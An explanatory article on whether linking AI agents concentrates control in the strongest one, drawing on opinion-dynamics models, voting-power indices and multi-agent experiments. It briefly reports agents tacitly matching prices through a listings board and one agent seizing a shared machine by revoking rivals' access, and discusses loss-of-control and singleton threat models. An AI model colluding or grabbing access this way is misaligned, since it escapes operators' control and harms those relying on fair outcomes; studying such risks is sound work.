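# Whether connecting AI agents concentrates control in the most capable agent

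## What it means for one agent to control the others

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions, for example by sending messages, running code or placing orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the model plans, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. When two or more agents can affect what the others know or do, they form a network, which raises the question of who decides what the network does. The most capable agent might decide for all of them, or the others might outvote it, ignore it or leave the work to it.

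Reid and colleagues consulted ordinary businesses in mid-2026 and concluded that they had plenty of agents but rarely built them into a coordinated system. The main exception was coding assistants, which start worker agents and give them parts of a job. AI laboratories have gone much further. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mentions a run in which OpenAI used about ten thousand agents in parallel and proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time.

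### How agents connect

A link is any channel through which one agent's behaviour can change another's, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both can edit.

In an assigned team, the designer chooses each agent's role. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) examines a common arrangement in which a manager agent reviews the workers' output and can return it for another attempt. Agents in an open discussion don't need a chain of command. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents with identical instructions that shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They reviewed one another's finds, but a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on which finds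 counted.

Agents can also choose their own links. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) built a testbed of 100 agents in which each recipient of a message decided how strongly to connect to the sender. Some types of agent became far more central than others. In a market, prices alone can link agents. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers, and even after the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Agents that share a computer or a body of code can interfere with each other without communicating at all.

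### What "most capable" can mean

Researchers rank agents in several ways. Minegishi and colleagues call a model stronger when it scores higher on standard benchmarks than others in its family, or when it is larger, if the developer publishes the size. Zhang and Krishnamurthy count newer versions and models with more parameters as stronger. These measures mostly agree within a family but may disagree when a large old model is compared with a small new one, so a claim that "the strongest agent won" depends on the ranking used.

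For the question of control, capability is most usefully defined as how well an agent does tasks on its own, before anyone connects it to others. Even this varies by task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, calls present capabilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. The best programmer in a network may therefore be a poor negotiator. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, gives the extreme example of a pocket calculator, which is nearly perfect at arithmetic but useless for proving a theorem.

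An agent's capabilities also depend on the software around its model, which supplies tools, memory and permissions, so two agents that run on the same model can differ greatly in what they can do. On a shared machine, an administrator's password may give an agent more control than greater intelligence would.

### Authority, influence, gains and burden

Discussions of which agent is "in charge" of a network often confuse authority, influence, gains, and burden. Authority is the right, given by the system's design, to assign work or make the final decision. Influence is how much the group's outcome changes when one agent's starting position changes. Gains are what each agent, or the person or firm behind it, gets from the outcome. Burden is each one's share of the work and cost.

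An invented case shows how much these can differ. A bakery, a florist and a bookshop share a delivery van, and each has an agent that helps plan the daily route. The florist's agent runs on a much stronger model than the other two. The bakery owns the van, so its agent must approve the route before the van leaves, but it cannot impose one. The bookshop's agent happens to post its proposal first each morning, and the others mostly adjust that proposal. Someone could replay the same morning many times, changing only one agent's opening proposal, and count how often the final route changes.

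| Agent | Approves the route | Replays in which its proposal changes the route | Daily saving for its shop | Share of planning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery's | Yes | 10% | £40 | 10% |
| Florist's (strongest) | No | 25% | £15 | 80% |
| Bookshop's | No | 60% | £10 | 10% |

The bakery's agent has the authority and the largest gain, but it gains the most only because the bakery sends out the most parcels. The bookshop's agent has the most influence, and the strongest agent ranks first only in work. No agent controls the others, though an observer who looked at any single column would conclude that one did.

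An agent controls the network if it can decide what the network does even when the other agents disagree. A high score in one column is not enough for that. The bookshop's agent gets its way as long as no other agent objects. If the other two preferred a different route, the bakery's agent would withhold its approval, but it has no other power, so it could not impose the route it preferred.

Economists and political scientists have described the same gap in human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who has had no time to study the options does better to approve the subordinate's suggestion than to risk picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority.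 From here on, "authority" on its own means formal authority. An orchestrator that sees only short summaries from a stronger worker could easily be in that boss's position. *The Concept of Power*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957), imagines a company president whose new policies are all obeyed immediately. An investigation then finds that the head of sales had suggested each policy to the president beforehand.

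Dahl's rule of thumb is that A has power over B to the extent that A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep right has no power over those who were keeping right anyway. This distinction matters for AI because agents built on the same model often make the same choice independently, so a group that adopts its strongest member's initial position may have done so without that member's influence. William Riker's 1964 article *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* gives a blunter test, under which anyone who cannot narrow the range of outcomes by their own action has no control over the future.

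Authority is the easiest of the four to inspect, since much of it is set by settings and permissions. *AuthorityLens* (2026) compares three coding systems, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, across 13 configurations. Full access in Codex barely changed what the whole system was authorized to do, but it concentrated that authority in the one assistant carrying out the work. In Gemini CLI, a second model that reviewed actions increased how much joint participation the system required. Extra agents alone did not have that effect. A newly spawned agent could hold the same permissions as its parent and use them without anyone's agreement, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how many checks a system has.

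An agent also doesn't have to be more capable than the others to control them. Anthropic told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language and each unaware at first of the other two. In many runs, one instance ended the contest and took full control by revoking the others' access to the machine.

### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that when agents of unequal capability connect, the most capable one will prevail. It would persuade the others by arguing better, see further ahead in a negotiation, and in a fight over a shared machine lock the others out before they could respond. Minegishi and colleagues found some support for this in a game with no right answer. Groups that mixed models from one family most often settled on the meaningless label that the strongest model had started with. When the researchers mixed models of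 about the same size from different families, no model clearly prevailed, which is what one would expect if the capability gap causes the effect.

The opposing expectation is that greater capability gives an agent little control over the others, or even puts it at a disadvantage. Weaker models are usually cheaper to run, so there may be many more of them, and they could outvote the stronger ones. Zhang and Krishnamurthy found that the roles written into agents' instructions could put weaker agents at the centre of a network and leave stronger ones at its edge. Weaker agents may also leave the work to a strong one. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that if one member of a human group will do a job regardless, the rest have little reason to help.

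These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different columns of the table. A strong agent could win every argument and still do nearly all the work. A strong agent in a central position is also not necessarily bad for the group. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to sort themselves into complementary colours. The experimenters kept the same mix of larger and smaller models and varied only where the larger ones sat. Groups with the larger models at the centre ended with 1.5 fewer clashes than groups with them at the edge when there were 8 agents, and 10.6 fewer when there were 50.

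The stakes are highest for catastrophic risk, particularly what the *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. One hope is that many connected agents, each of them limited, would check one another. Hyland and colleagues want developers to build systems this way, but they warn of a "de facto monolith", in which one part has enough capability, information and power to dictate to the rest. A highly capable orchestrator with unrestricted access to all information and tools would recreate the monolith one level up, with one agent in charge of the others. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

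Spreading control out does not make a network safe, however. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a group of agents may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no member has individually. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. In that case, there might be no single most capable agent worth monitoring.

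### When nobody is in charge

Networks can also do badly with no dominant agent in sight, and it is easy to mistake the result for a struggle over control.

A collective action problem is a situation in which each agent's best choice for itself leaves the group worse off than it could be. For example, a spectator at a football match can see better by standing up, but if everyone stands, nobody sees better than before and they are all less comfortable.

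Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's example of a wet meadow. Two neighbours who own the meadow together can agree to drain it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners will struggle to do the same, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. An owner who does nothing free-rides if the others drain the meadow anyway. If they all hold back, the meadow stays wet and strictly speaking nobody has free-ridden, although the same incentive caused the failure.

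A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome that arises because agents do not match or divide their actions well, even when their interests agree. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with AI drivers. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, although neither had anything to gain by blocking the vehicle. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents with the same goal can talk, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow. Any of the agents can take this temporary lead, so it need not be the most capable one.

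### The order of the checks

Anyone judging a particular network can take the questions below in order, since there is little point in asking whether an agent's control will last before establishing that the agent has any.

1. Measure influence. Change one agent's starting position, run the network again and see how far the outcome moves. Then see how unequally the agents share that influence, which is its concentration.
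2. Compare the manager that the designer appointed, if there is one, with the agent that the others follow or choose to link to.
3. Give the group a choice with no correct answer, so that superior knowledge cannot explain whose choice prevails.
4. Give it a question that does have a correct answer, put the decisive facts in one member's hands, and see whether the group follows that member.
5. Work out who comes out ahead in bargaining, competition and open conflict.
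6. Work out who contributes and who free-rides.
7. Look for failures that arise because the agents act alike, since uniform behaviour can pass for obedience to a leader.
8. Where the network has a collective action problem or keeps failing to coordinate, compare the remedies that need a dominant agent with those that do not.
9. Ask whether an agent that leads in capability today could use that lead to secure a larger one, and whether anything would stop it.

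## Measuring how influence is shared

In the delivery-van example, the replay results of 10%, 25% and 60% give the bakery's agent 11% of the influence, the florist's 26% and the bookshop's 63%. Replays take time and money, and they don't show why one agent has more influence than another. To explain this, researchers mostly use models that statisticians and sociologists built for human groups.

### When agents average one another's views

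The simplest is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent's view is a number, such as the percentage of a budget it would spend on security. In every round, each agent replaces its view with a weighted average of the group's views, including its own:

bᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here bᵢ(t) is agent i's view in round t, Wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's view, and Σⱼ means "add up over every agent j". No weight is negative, each agent's weights add up to 1, and they stay the same from round to round. Take three agents with these weights:

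| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agent C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Suppose A starts at 100 and B and C start at 0. After one round, A is at 80 and the others are at 40. After two rounds, A is at 72 and the others are at 56, and all three eventually converge to 66.7. Because B and C started at 0, that value comes entirely from A's 100, so A's long-run influence is 2/3.

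Influence can also be calculated without running the rounds. An agent's influence is the sum, over every agent that listens to it, of the listener's influence times the weight the listener gives it. (In matrix terms, the influences form a left eigenvector of W.) If A's influence is s, B and C hold 1 − s between them, so s = 0.8s + 0.4(1 − s), which gives s = 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each.

If A's weight on itself falls to 0.6 and it splits the rest between B and C, its influence falls to 1/2. If A's weight on itself stays at 0.8 but B and C each cut their weight on A to 0.1, its influence falls to 1/3, an equal share. In this example, A's influence is always d/(d + g), where d is the weight that B and C each put on A, and g is the total weight that A puts on B and C.

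That formula does not include capability, so a capable agent and a poor one with the same weights would have the same influence. Greater capability increases an agent's influence only if it makes the agent harder to persuade or makes the others defer to it. An agent that is merely confident may get both advantages.

### Turning shares into one number

The effective number of controllers is one divided by the sum of the squared influences. For A, B and C that is 1/(4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36) = 2, so influence is as concentrated as if two agents shared it equally. When A's influence falls to 1/2, the effective number rises to 2.7.

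The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average absolute difference between two members' shares, divided by twice the mean share. The average covers all ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. The coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

| How influence is divided | Largest share | Effective number | Gini |
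|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 33% | 3 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 50% | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 67% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, and 97 agents with none | 67% | 2 | 0.98 |

Adding 97 idle agents to a network of three raises the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.98, even though the original three still share influence in the same way. The effective number stays at 2, so it is better for comparing networks of different sizes.

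The effective number can also hide one agent's control. The third and fourth rows have the same effective number, but suppose the group answers yes-or-no questions by checking whether its final average is above 50. With 2/3 of the influence, A decides the answer whenever it starts at one extreme, even if both of the others start at the opposite extreme. With two equal agents, neither can do that. "Two effective controllers" can therefore describe a group that one agent controls, so anyone who reports the effective number should also give the largest share.

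The meaning of either number also depends on the shares used to calculate it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports Gini coefficients for 13 populations of language-model agents that chose among 48 songs. The average was 0.446 when the agents chose independently, 0.706 under weak social influence, and 0.794 under strong social influence. These coefficients describe the popularity of songs, so they are not evidence that any agent led the others. The songs were also unequally popular when the agents chose independently, so inequality alone is not evidence of influence.

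### Agents that hold on to their first view

DeGroot's agents forget where they started. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a pull back towards each agent's first view:

bᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λᵢ) bᵢ(0) + λᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

The new symbols are bᵢ(0), agent i's initial view, and λᵢ, its openness to the discussion, which ranges from 0 to 1. An agent with λᵢ = 0 never changes its view. If λᵢ = 1 for every agent, the model reduces to the DeGroot model.

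When every agent is stubborn, none can move the others very far. If the weights stay as in the table, A starts at 100, the others start at 0, and every agent's openness is 0.5, the agents never agree. A ends at 87.5 and the others at 25, so the group's average is 46. A's influence on that average is therefore about 0.46, well below its earlier 2/3.

The result is very different when only A is stubborn. If B and C are fully open and A has λ = 0.99, the group ends up at 100, though the discussion takes longer. A has total influence despite its tiny attachment to its first view, because B and C have no attachment to theirs. The survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) notes that stubbornness turns into social power in both models.

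This seems to matter for groups of language-model agents. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to discussions among five agents and found an average openness above 80% for every language model it tested. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to groups of five agents that discussed multiple-choice questions for five rounds. The fit was close, with a mean squared error of about 0.002 on the agents' stated probabilities. A few agents held most of the influence, and the stubborn agents within a group had the most.

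However, the weights changed from question to question, so an agent that dominates one discussion may not dominate the next. A good fit also doesn't show that one agent persuaded another, because the fitted weights may reflect independent agreement rather than influence.

### When a large group escapes its leaders

Adding agents does not always dilute the influence of the leading one. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model agents that start with independent, noisy estimates of some true value and then average them as in the DeGroot model. As the group grows, everyone's view converges on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. Otherwise, that agent's error continues to affect everyone's view, however large the group becomes.

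The condition is easy to check when all links run both ways and agents weigh their neighbours equally, since influence is then proportional to the number of neighbours. In a ring of 1,000 agents, each has 1/1,000 of the influence. In a star, where one hub talks to everyone and the others talk only to the hub, the hub has half of the influence whether there are ten other agents or ten thousand. (This assumes that each agent also keeps the same small weight on its own view, without which the views in a star would swing back and forth forever.)

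A small group can dominate with much less attention than a hub gets. Suppose the truth is 0, a panel of five agents starts at 1, and thousands of others start at 0 but each give the panel at least 5% of their weight. After one round, every outsider has moved to at least 0.05. Only the panel could bring them back to 0, but if it had enough influence to do that, it also had enough to pull them away from the truth. Golub and Jackson use this argument to show that a group of fixed size undermines the crowd's accuracy if everyone keeps giving it some minimum of attention, even indirectly, as the network grows. A handful of agents that write the summaries everyone else reads could easily be such a group.

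The condition concerns accuracy, however, and a network can meet it while most of its agents have no influence. In a network of 10,000 agents, 100 could each hold 1% of the influence and the rest none. If the number of influential agents grows with the square root of the network's size, the largest share still shrinks toward zero and the group still finds the truth, but a smaller and smaller fraction of the agents holds all the influence.

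The theorem also assumes that every agent starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that when some agents start with none, a network that would otherwise pass the test may lose many of its members' initial signals. Roughly, an informed agent's signal counts for all the uninformed agents nearest to it, so a well-placed agent's signal gets the weight of a whole neighbourhood.

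### When winning makes an agent harder to move

So far the weights have been fixed. The DeGroot-Friedkin model, which Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, analyse in full, lets them change over a series of issues. After each issue, every agent sets its weight on itself equal to the influence it had over the outcome. It divides the rest among the others in fixed proportions. An agent that got its way last time therefore listens less next time. The rule is

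xᵢ(s+1) = [cᵢ / (1 − xᵢ(s))] / Σₖ [cₖ / (1 − xₖ(s))]

where xᵢ(s) is agent i's weight on itself during issue s, and cᵢ is its centrality, the influence it would have if no agent gave any weight to its own view. The sum runs over all agents k. If one agent already has a weight of 1 on itself, it keeps all the influence.

In the three-agent example, A's influence stays at 2/3 however many issues the group discusses. If B and C stop listening to each other and give that 0.1 of their weight to A instead, A's influence is 71% on the first issue, 75% on the second, 78% on the third and 80% on the fourth. It reaches 98% by the 94th and keeps rising towards 100%, because the weak link between B and C no longer limits it.

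Jia and colleagues prove that in any star network, where the other agents are connected only to a central one, the central agent ends up with all the influence. If each agent instead receives as much weight from the others as it gives, influence evens out unless one agent starts with all of it. Most networks end up in between, with influence building up among the most influential agents.

*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports that small deliberative groups changed over successive issues in ways that fit the theory. *Social power evolution in influence networks with stubborn individuals* (Tian, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to people who hold on to their first views. For AI agents, the mechanism depends on memory. An agent could become more stubborn after winning an argument if it keeps notes on whose advice the group took, but not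 if it begins each task with a blank record.

### Votes are not power

Some networks make decisions by voting, and a designer may give better models more votes. An agent's share of the votes can be a badly misleading measure of its influence.

Suppose three agents have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The first agent can pass a proposal with the help of either of the others. The second and third have only 50 votes between them, so they can't pass anything without the first. Each of these two changes the outcome only when the first agent is in favour and the other is against, so they have equal power even though one has 49 votes and the other has 1.

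Voting-power indices measure each agent's influence. The Banzhaf index counts how often an agent's departure would make a winning combination lose. The first agent is critical in three combinations and the others in one each, so their shares of power are 60%, 20% and 20%. The Shapley-Shubik index counts how often each agent brings the total up to the quota when agents join in every possible order. The first agent is decisive in four of the six orders and the others in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

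With 50 votes, the first agent can block any proposal but cannot pass one alone, much like the bakery's agent in the van example. Moving one vote from the second agent to the first would give the first 51 votes and complete control.

Both indices treat voters as independent, but AI agents often aren't. If the second and third agents run on the same model and always vote alike, they form a bloc of 50 that can also block any decision, so power splits evenly between the bloc and the first agent. An index calculated from the voting rules alone would not reflect this.

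### Links, messages and attention

An observer who can't inspect the weights usually falls back on what is visible, such as who is linked to whom or who talks most. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* offers a theory of why visible links can be a poor guide. An agent may have access to many messages but take in only some of them, so the paper separates exposure from realized influence. It first gives each source a score, rᵢⱼ, which is reader i's exposure to source j multiplied by j's social power. A source has high social power if agents that themselves receive a lot of attention pay attention to it. Realized influence is then

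Cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ rᵢₖ^(1/β)

where β is the attention width. Suppose a reader has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At β = 1 their influence on the reader matches those scores. At β = 10 it is nearly equal, at 35%, 33% and 32%. At β = 0.1 the first source has over 99%. The links are the same in all three cases.

If attention is narrow enough and one source outranks the others for nearly every reader, the effective number of controllers can't exceed eight, however large the network is. Wide attention removes that limit, but influence becomes fully equal only if all links run both ways and every agent has the same number of neighbours.

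The paper tested this on 24 agents that each held a different clue to a puzzle, with a confident but wrong agent at the centre. Moving from narrow to wide attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In the social deduction game Werewolf, with 16 agents, the gain was 61 points. All the agents ran on the same model, so the central agent dominated because of its position rather than greater capability. Smaller groups showed the same collapse. The experimenters set the attention width by choosing which messages each agent saw, so the results don't show how narrow the attention of ordinary agents is.

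Message counts alone are no more reliable than link counts as a measure of influence, because talking a lot can help or hurt the speaker. In *Time to Talk* (2025), people played the party game Mafia with a language-model agent among them, and the most talkative players were significantly more likely to be voted out. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), by contrast, agents negotiated a shared budget for the people they represented, and those instructed to write at length had more influence.

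The budget study measured influence by how similar each person's preferred budget was to the final one. This measure has a different flaw. Someone whose preferences were average from the start will end up close to the result without having influenced anyone, like Dahl's man on the street corner. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) counts how often agents mention one another by name or nominate one another to speak next. These counts measure attention, but a group may mention an agent often because it keeps rejecting the agent's proposals.

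### Change one agent and run it again

The direct test, used in the van example, avoids these problems because it changes one agent's starting view and nothing else.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the test also needs reruns with nothing changed, for comparison. If the van's route differs in 10% of those reruns, the bakery agent's score of 10% is just noise. The test should also vary the order in which agents speak, since agents that spoke later in the budget negotiations had more influence.

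*CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to 30 small multi-agent systems. It replaces one agent's output with a valid response that is as different as possible, runs the rest of the system, and measures how much the final text changes and whether different agents take part. The resulting rankings, and those from two standard measures of network centrality, are then compared with a reference ranking from a statistical model of each system. In systems where a router picks which chain of agents will run, the centrality measures never matched the reference on the most influential agent, while the rerun method matched it 93% of the time. Where an orchestrator handled every message, all the methods identified it as the most influential agent. In simple chains, one of the centrality measures did better than the reruns, at 48% against 35%. A map of the links may therefore be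 enough for a very simple system, but relying on it is risky once agents can choose the route. The measure of change is also imperfect, because the wording of the final text can change a lot while the decision in it stays the same.

In a long discussion, an early change can alter everything that follows. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes a method called C3 that freezes the conversation before one agent speaks, samples several alternative messages from that agent, and compares what happens after each. This isolates the influence of one message but captures little of the influence an agent gains through steady pressure.

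Changing one agent's view shows how much influence that agent has. Finding out whether capability is the reason requires swapping the model. The cleanest test swaps the models of two agents and keeps their roles, instructions and links the same. If the influence stays with the position, the stronger model had it because of its position. If the influence moves with the model, the cause may be capability or a habit such as stubbornness.

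Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, came close to measuring how influence is shared. They used groups of seven agents to judge whether news claims were true. One agent, the hub, gave the final verdict, and the others were split evenly between GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5. Groups were right 82% of the time with GPT-4o as the hub and 77% with GPT-3.5. Because the hub had the final say in both cases, this difference shows how much the result depends on the hub's model, not whether the stronger model won more influence. The hub also agreed more often with agents that ran on its own model. When GPT-4o was the hub, it agreed with the GPT-4o agents 87% of the time and with the GPT-3.5 agents 74% of the time. Han and colleagues read this as a bias towards familiar reasoning, but two copies of a model often agree even without such a bias.

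The choice of intervention also affects which agents appear to matter. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored how evenly importance was spread across agents in teams with an orchestrator. A score of 1 means that every agent matters equally. On a planning task, removing agents and rerunning the team gave a score of 0.58, because a team without its orchestrator can barely function. Replacing each agent's model while keeping its role gave 0.93. The team depended mostly on the orchestrator's role rather than its model, but someone who only tried removal would conclude that the model was crucial.

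Lu and colleagues also found that removing one agent at a time understates the importance of agents that can replace each other. When two agents had the same role in a set of office tasks, the second added nothing, so removing either one made little difference. Testing combinations of agents, as the Shapley-Shubik index does for voters, solves this problem, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of agents. Asking a language model to guess the result without a given agent takes much less computation, but on the planning task its guesses disagreed with the real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases.

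Even a careful test on one question may only show which agent happened to lead that discussion. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) repeats discussions across many networks and statements, then calculates how much of the variation in influence is due to the agents themselves. If that share is near zero, the agents are largely interchangeable, even if every discussion has an obvious leader.

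A test for control must also put one agent in opposition to the rest. The lone agent starts with one view, all the others start with the opposite view, and the tester counts how often the lone agent prevails. Agent A, with 2/3 of the influence, would win every yes-or-no question, but the bookshop's agent would not, because the bakery's agent can withhold its approval.

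## Checking who leads: assigned managers, emergent leaders and self-formed links

In many networks, the designer appoints a leader, and anyone who can read the settings can see which agent it is. It is harder to find out whether the other agents follow that leader, and which agent they follow when the designer doesn't appoint one.

### The orchestrator and its workers

An orchestrator sends each worker its part of the task and whatever background the worker seems to need. The workers often work at the same time, and the orchestrator checks their reports before combining them. In the strictest version, the workers don't communicate with each other, so each learns about the rest of the job only from the orchestrator.

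The main argument for making the strongest model the orchestrator is that an orchestrator's mistakes do the most damage. Dividing the task badly can spoil the whole result, while a worker's error spoils only one part. The orchestrator also has to detect when two reports contradict each other and choose which to use. And since a system needs only one orchestrator, however many workers it has, using an expensive model there may add little to the total cost.

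This argument is weaker when the work is harder than dividing it up. A strong model that spends its time reading summaries has less time to write the proof or fix the code. If it can't check the summaries either, it is like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. Putting it in charge also creates a safety risk, because one agent then has both the most ability and the most authority, which is a step towards the monolith Hyland and colleagues warn about.

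### When a team beats one good agent

The designer first has to decide whether to have a team at all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same instructions, tools and computing budget.

| Arrangement | How the agents communicate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything |
| Independent | Agents work separately and the system pools their outputs |
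| Centralized | All messages go through an orchestrator |
| Decentralized | Agents message one another as peers |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message one another |

The comparison covered 260 configurations. It used models of varying capability from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks ranging from web browsing to software engineering.

The results depended heavily on the type of task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate parts, a centralized team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30 would rise to about 54. On a planning task in which each step limits the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. On web browsing, decentralized teams had a small advantage of 9.2%.

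Coordination makes teams do worse on some tasks. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one memory, but a team has to compress it into messages, which loses some of it. With a fixed amount of computing, the messages also leave less for the task. If one agent can already do much of the task, a team has little to gain. Kim and colleagues found that once a single agent's accuracy passed about 45%, adding agents tended to lower the score.

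In the 2026 version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, this threshold correctly predicted for 94% of validation configurations whether a team would help. The configurations came from two benchmarks of software and command-line work. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. That caution seems right, since their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it picks the best arrangement in 87% of new configurations.

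If the rule holds, a capable model could make all of a system's decisions without persuading or outvoting any other agent, because the designer leaves the others out.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of only 4.4, because an orchestrator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. An orchestrator could also throw out a correct result. These figures count errors rather than disagreements, so they don't measure how often an orchestrator overruled a worker that was right.

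### Whether the manager's ability matters

Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), in *Flag Game*, changed the manager's model and kept the rest of the team the same. Eight observers each see a small piece of a hidden national flag, name a country and give a reason. The manager never sees any of the flag, but reads these reports and picks a country. The observers learn of its choice, and the process repeats. The manager's last answer counts as the team's.

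With the same observers, teams were right 57% of the time under a GPT-5.4 manager and about 48% of the time under an older GPT-4o manager. The experiment had only 60 trials, so the gap is about five flags, and a different set of flags could easily shrink it. In the news-checking experiment by Han and colleagues, groups also did slightly better with the stronger model as the hub.

GPT-5.4 was not the better model in every role. Working alone from pieces of flags, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o named the right country about equally often, but GPT-5.4's wrong guesses were more likely to clash with what was visible. Shaw, in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an account from NTT Research, where Pavlova and Tanaka work, reports that the best result came from a GPT-5.4 manager with GPT-4o observers. A designer who follows this evidence would choose a manager for its skill at weighing reports,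 and the workers may need a different skill.

Without a manager, the ranking of the models depended on how the agents communicated. Groups of GPT-4o agents did better when they talked in pairs, while groups of GPT-5.4 agents did better when everyone saw every report. Among GPT-4o agents that talked in pairs, accuracy peaked at 16 agents, and larger groups increasingly split between the right country and another plausible one. A manager prevents such a split because only its answer counts.

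For the same reason, the game is a poor test of control. The manager has complete authority over the final answer, but all its information comes from the observers, so one persuasive observer could in effect choose the country. Testing for this would require changing a single observer's report and seeing whether the manager's answer changed. How the agents use the reports may also matter more than which agent is in charge. When all the agents saw every report, changing the instructions for using them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%, about three times the gap between the two managers.

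Appointing a manager can also change very little. Anthropic asked swarms of agents to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own machine, and each swarm had a forum, a shared store of code and 12 hours. One version of the instructions told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which teams to form, such as programmers and play testers. A third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference, and all three versions produced bad games, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human player could follow.

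The choice of model mattered more for how the agents worked together. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

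Each swarm ran on a single model, so the CEO was no more capable than its staff. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the title and gives little evidence about what a stronger manager would do. The quality of the game also doesn't show whether agents obeyed the CEO, because they could follow it faithfully and still build a bad game.

A manager sometimes makes a team clearly worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours for problems such as writing faster code for graphics chips or completing formal proofs. Most of their teams had no manager or assigned roles, only a forum where any agent could post or read notes. On 8 of 12 tasks, the average team of ten scored higher than the best of ten agents working alone.

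For three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned the work and collected the reports. These teams did worse than both the forum teams and the same number of agents working alone. On one task, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share discoveries only through it.

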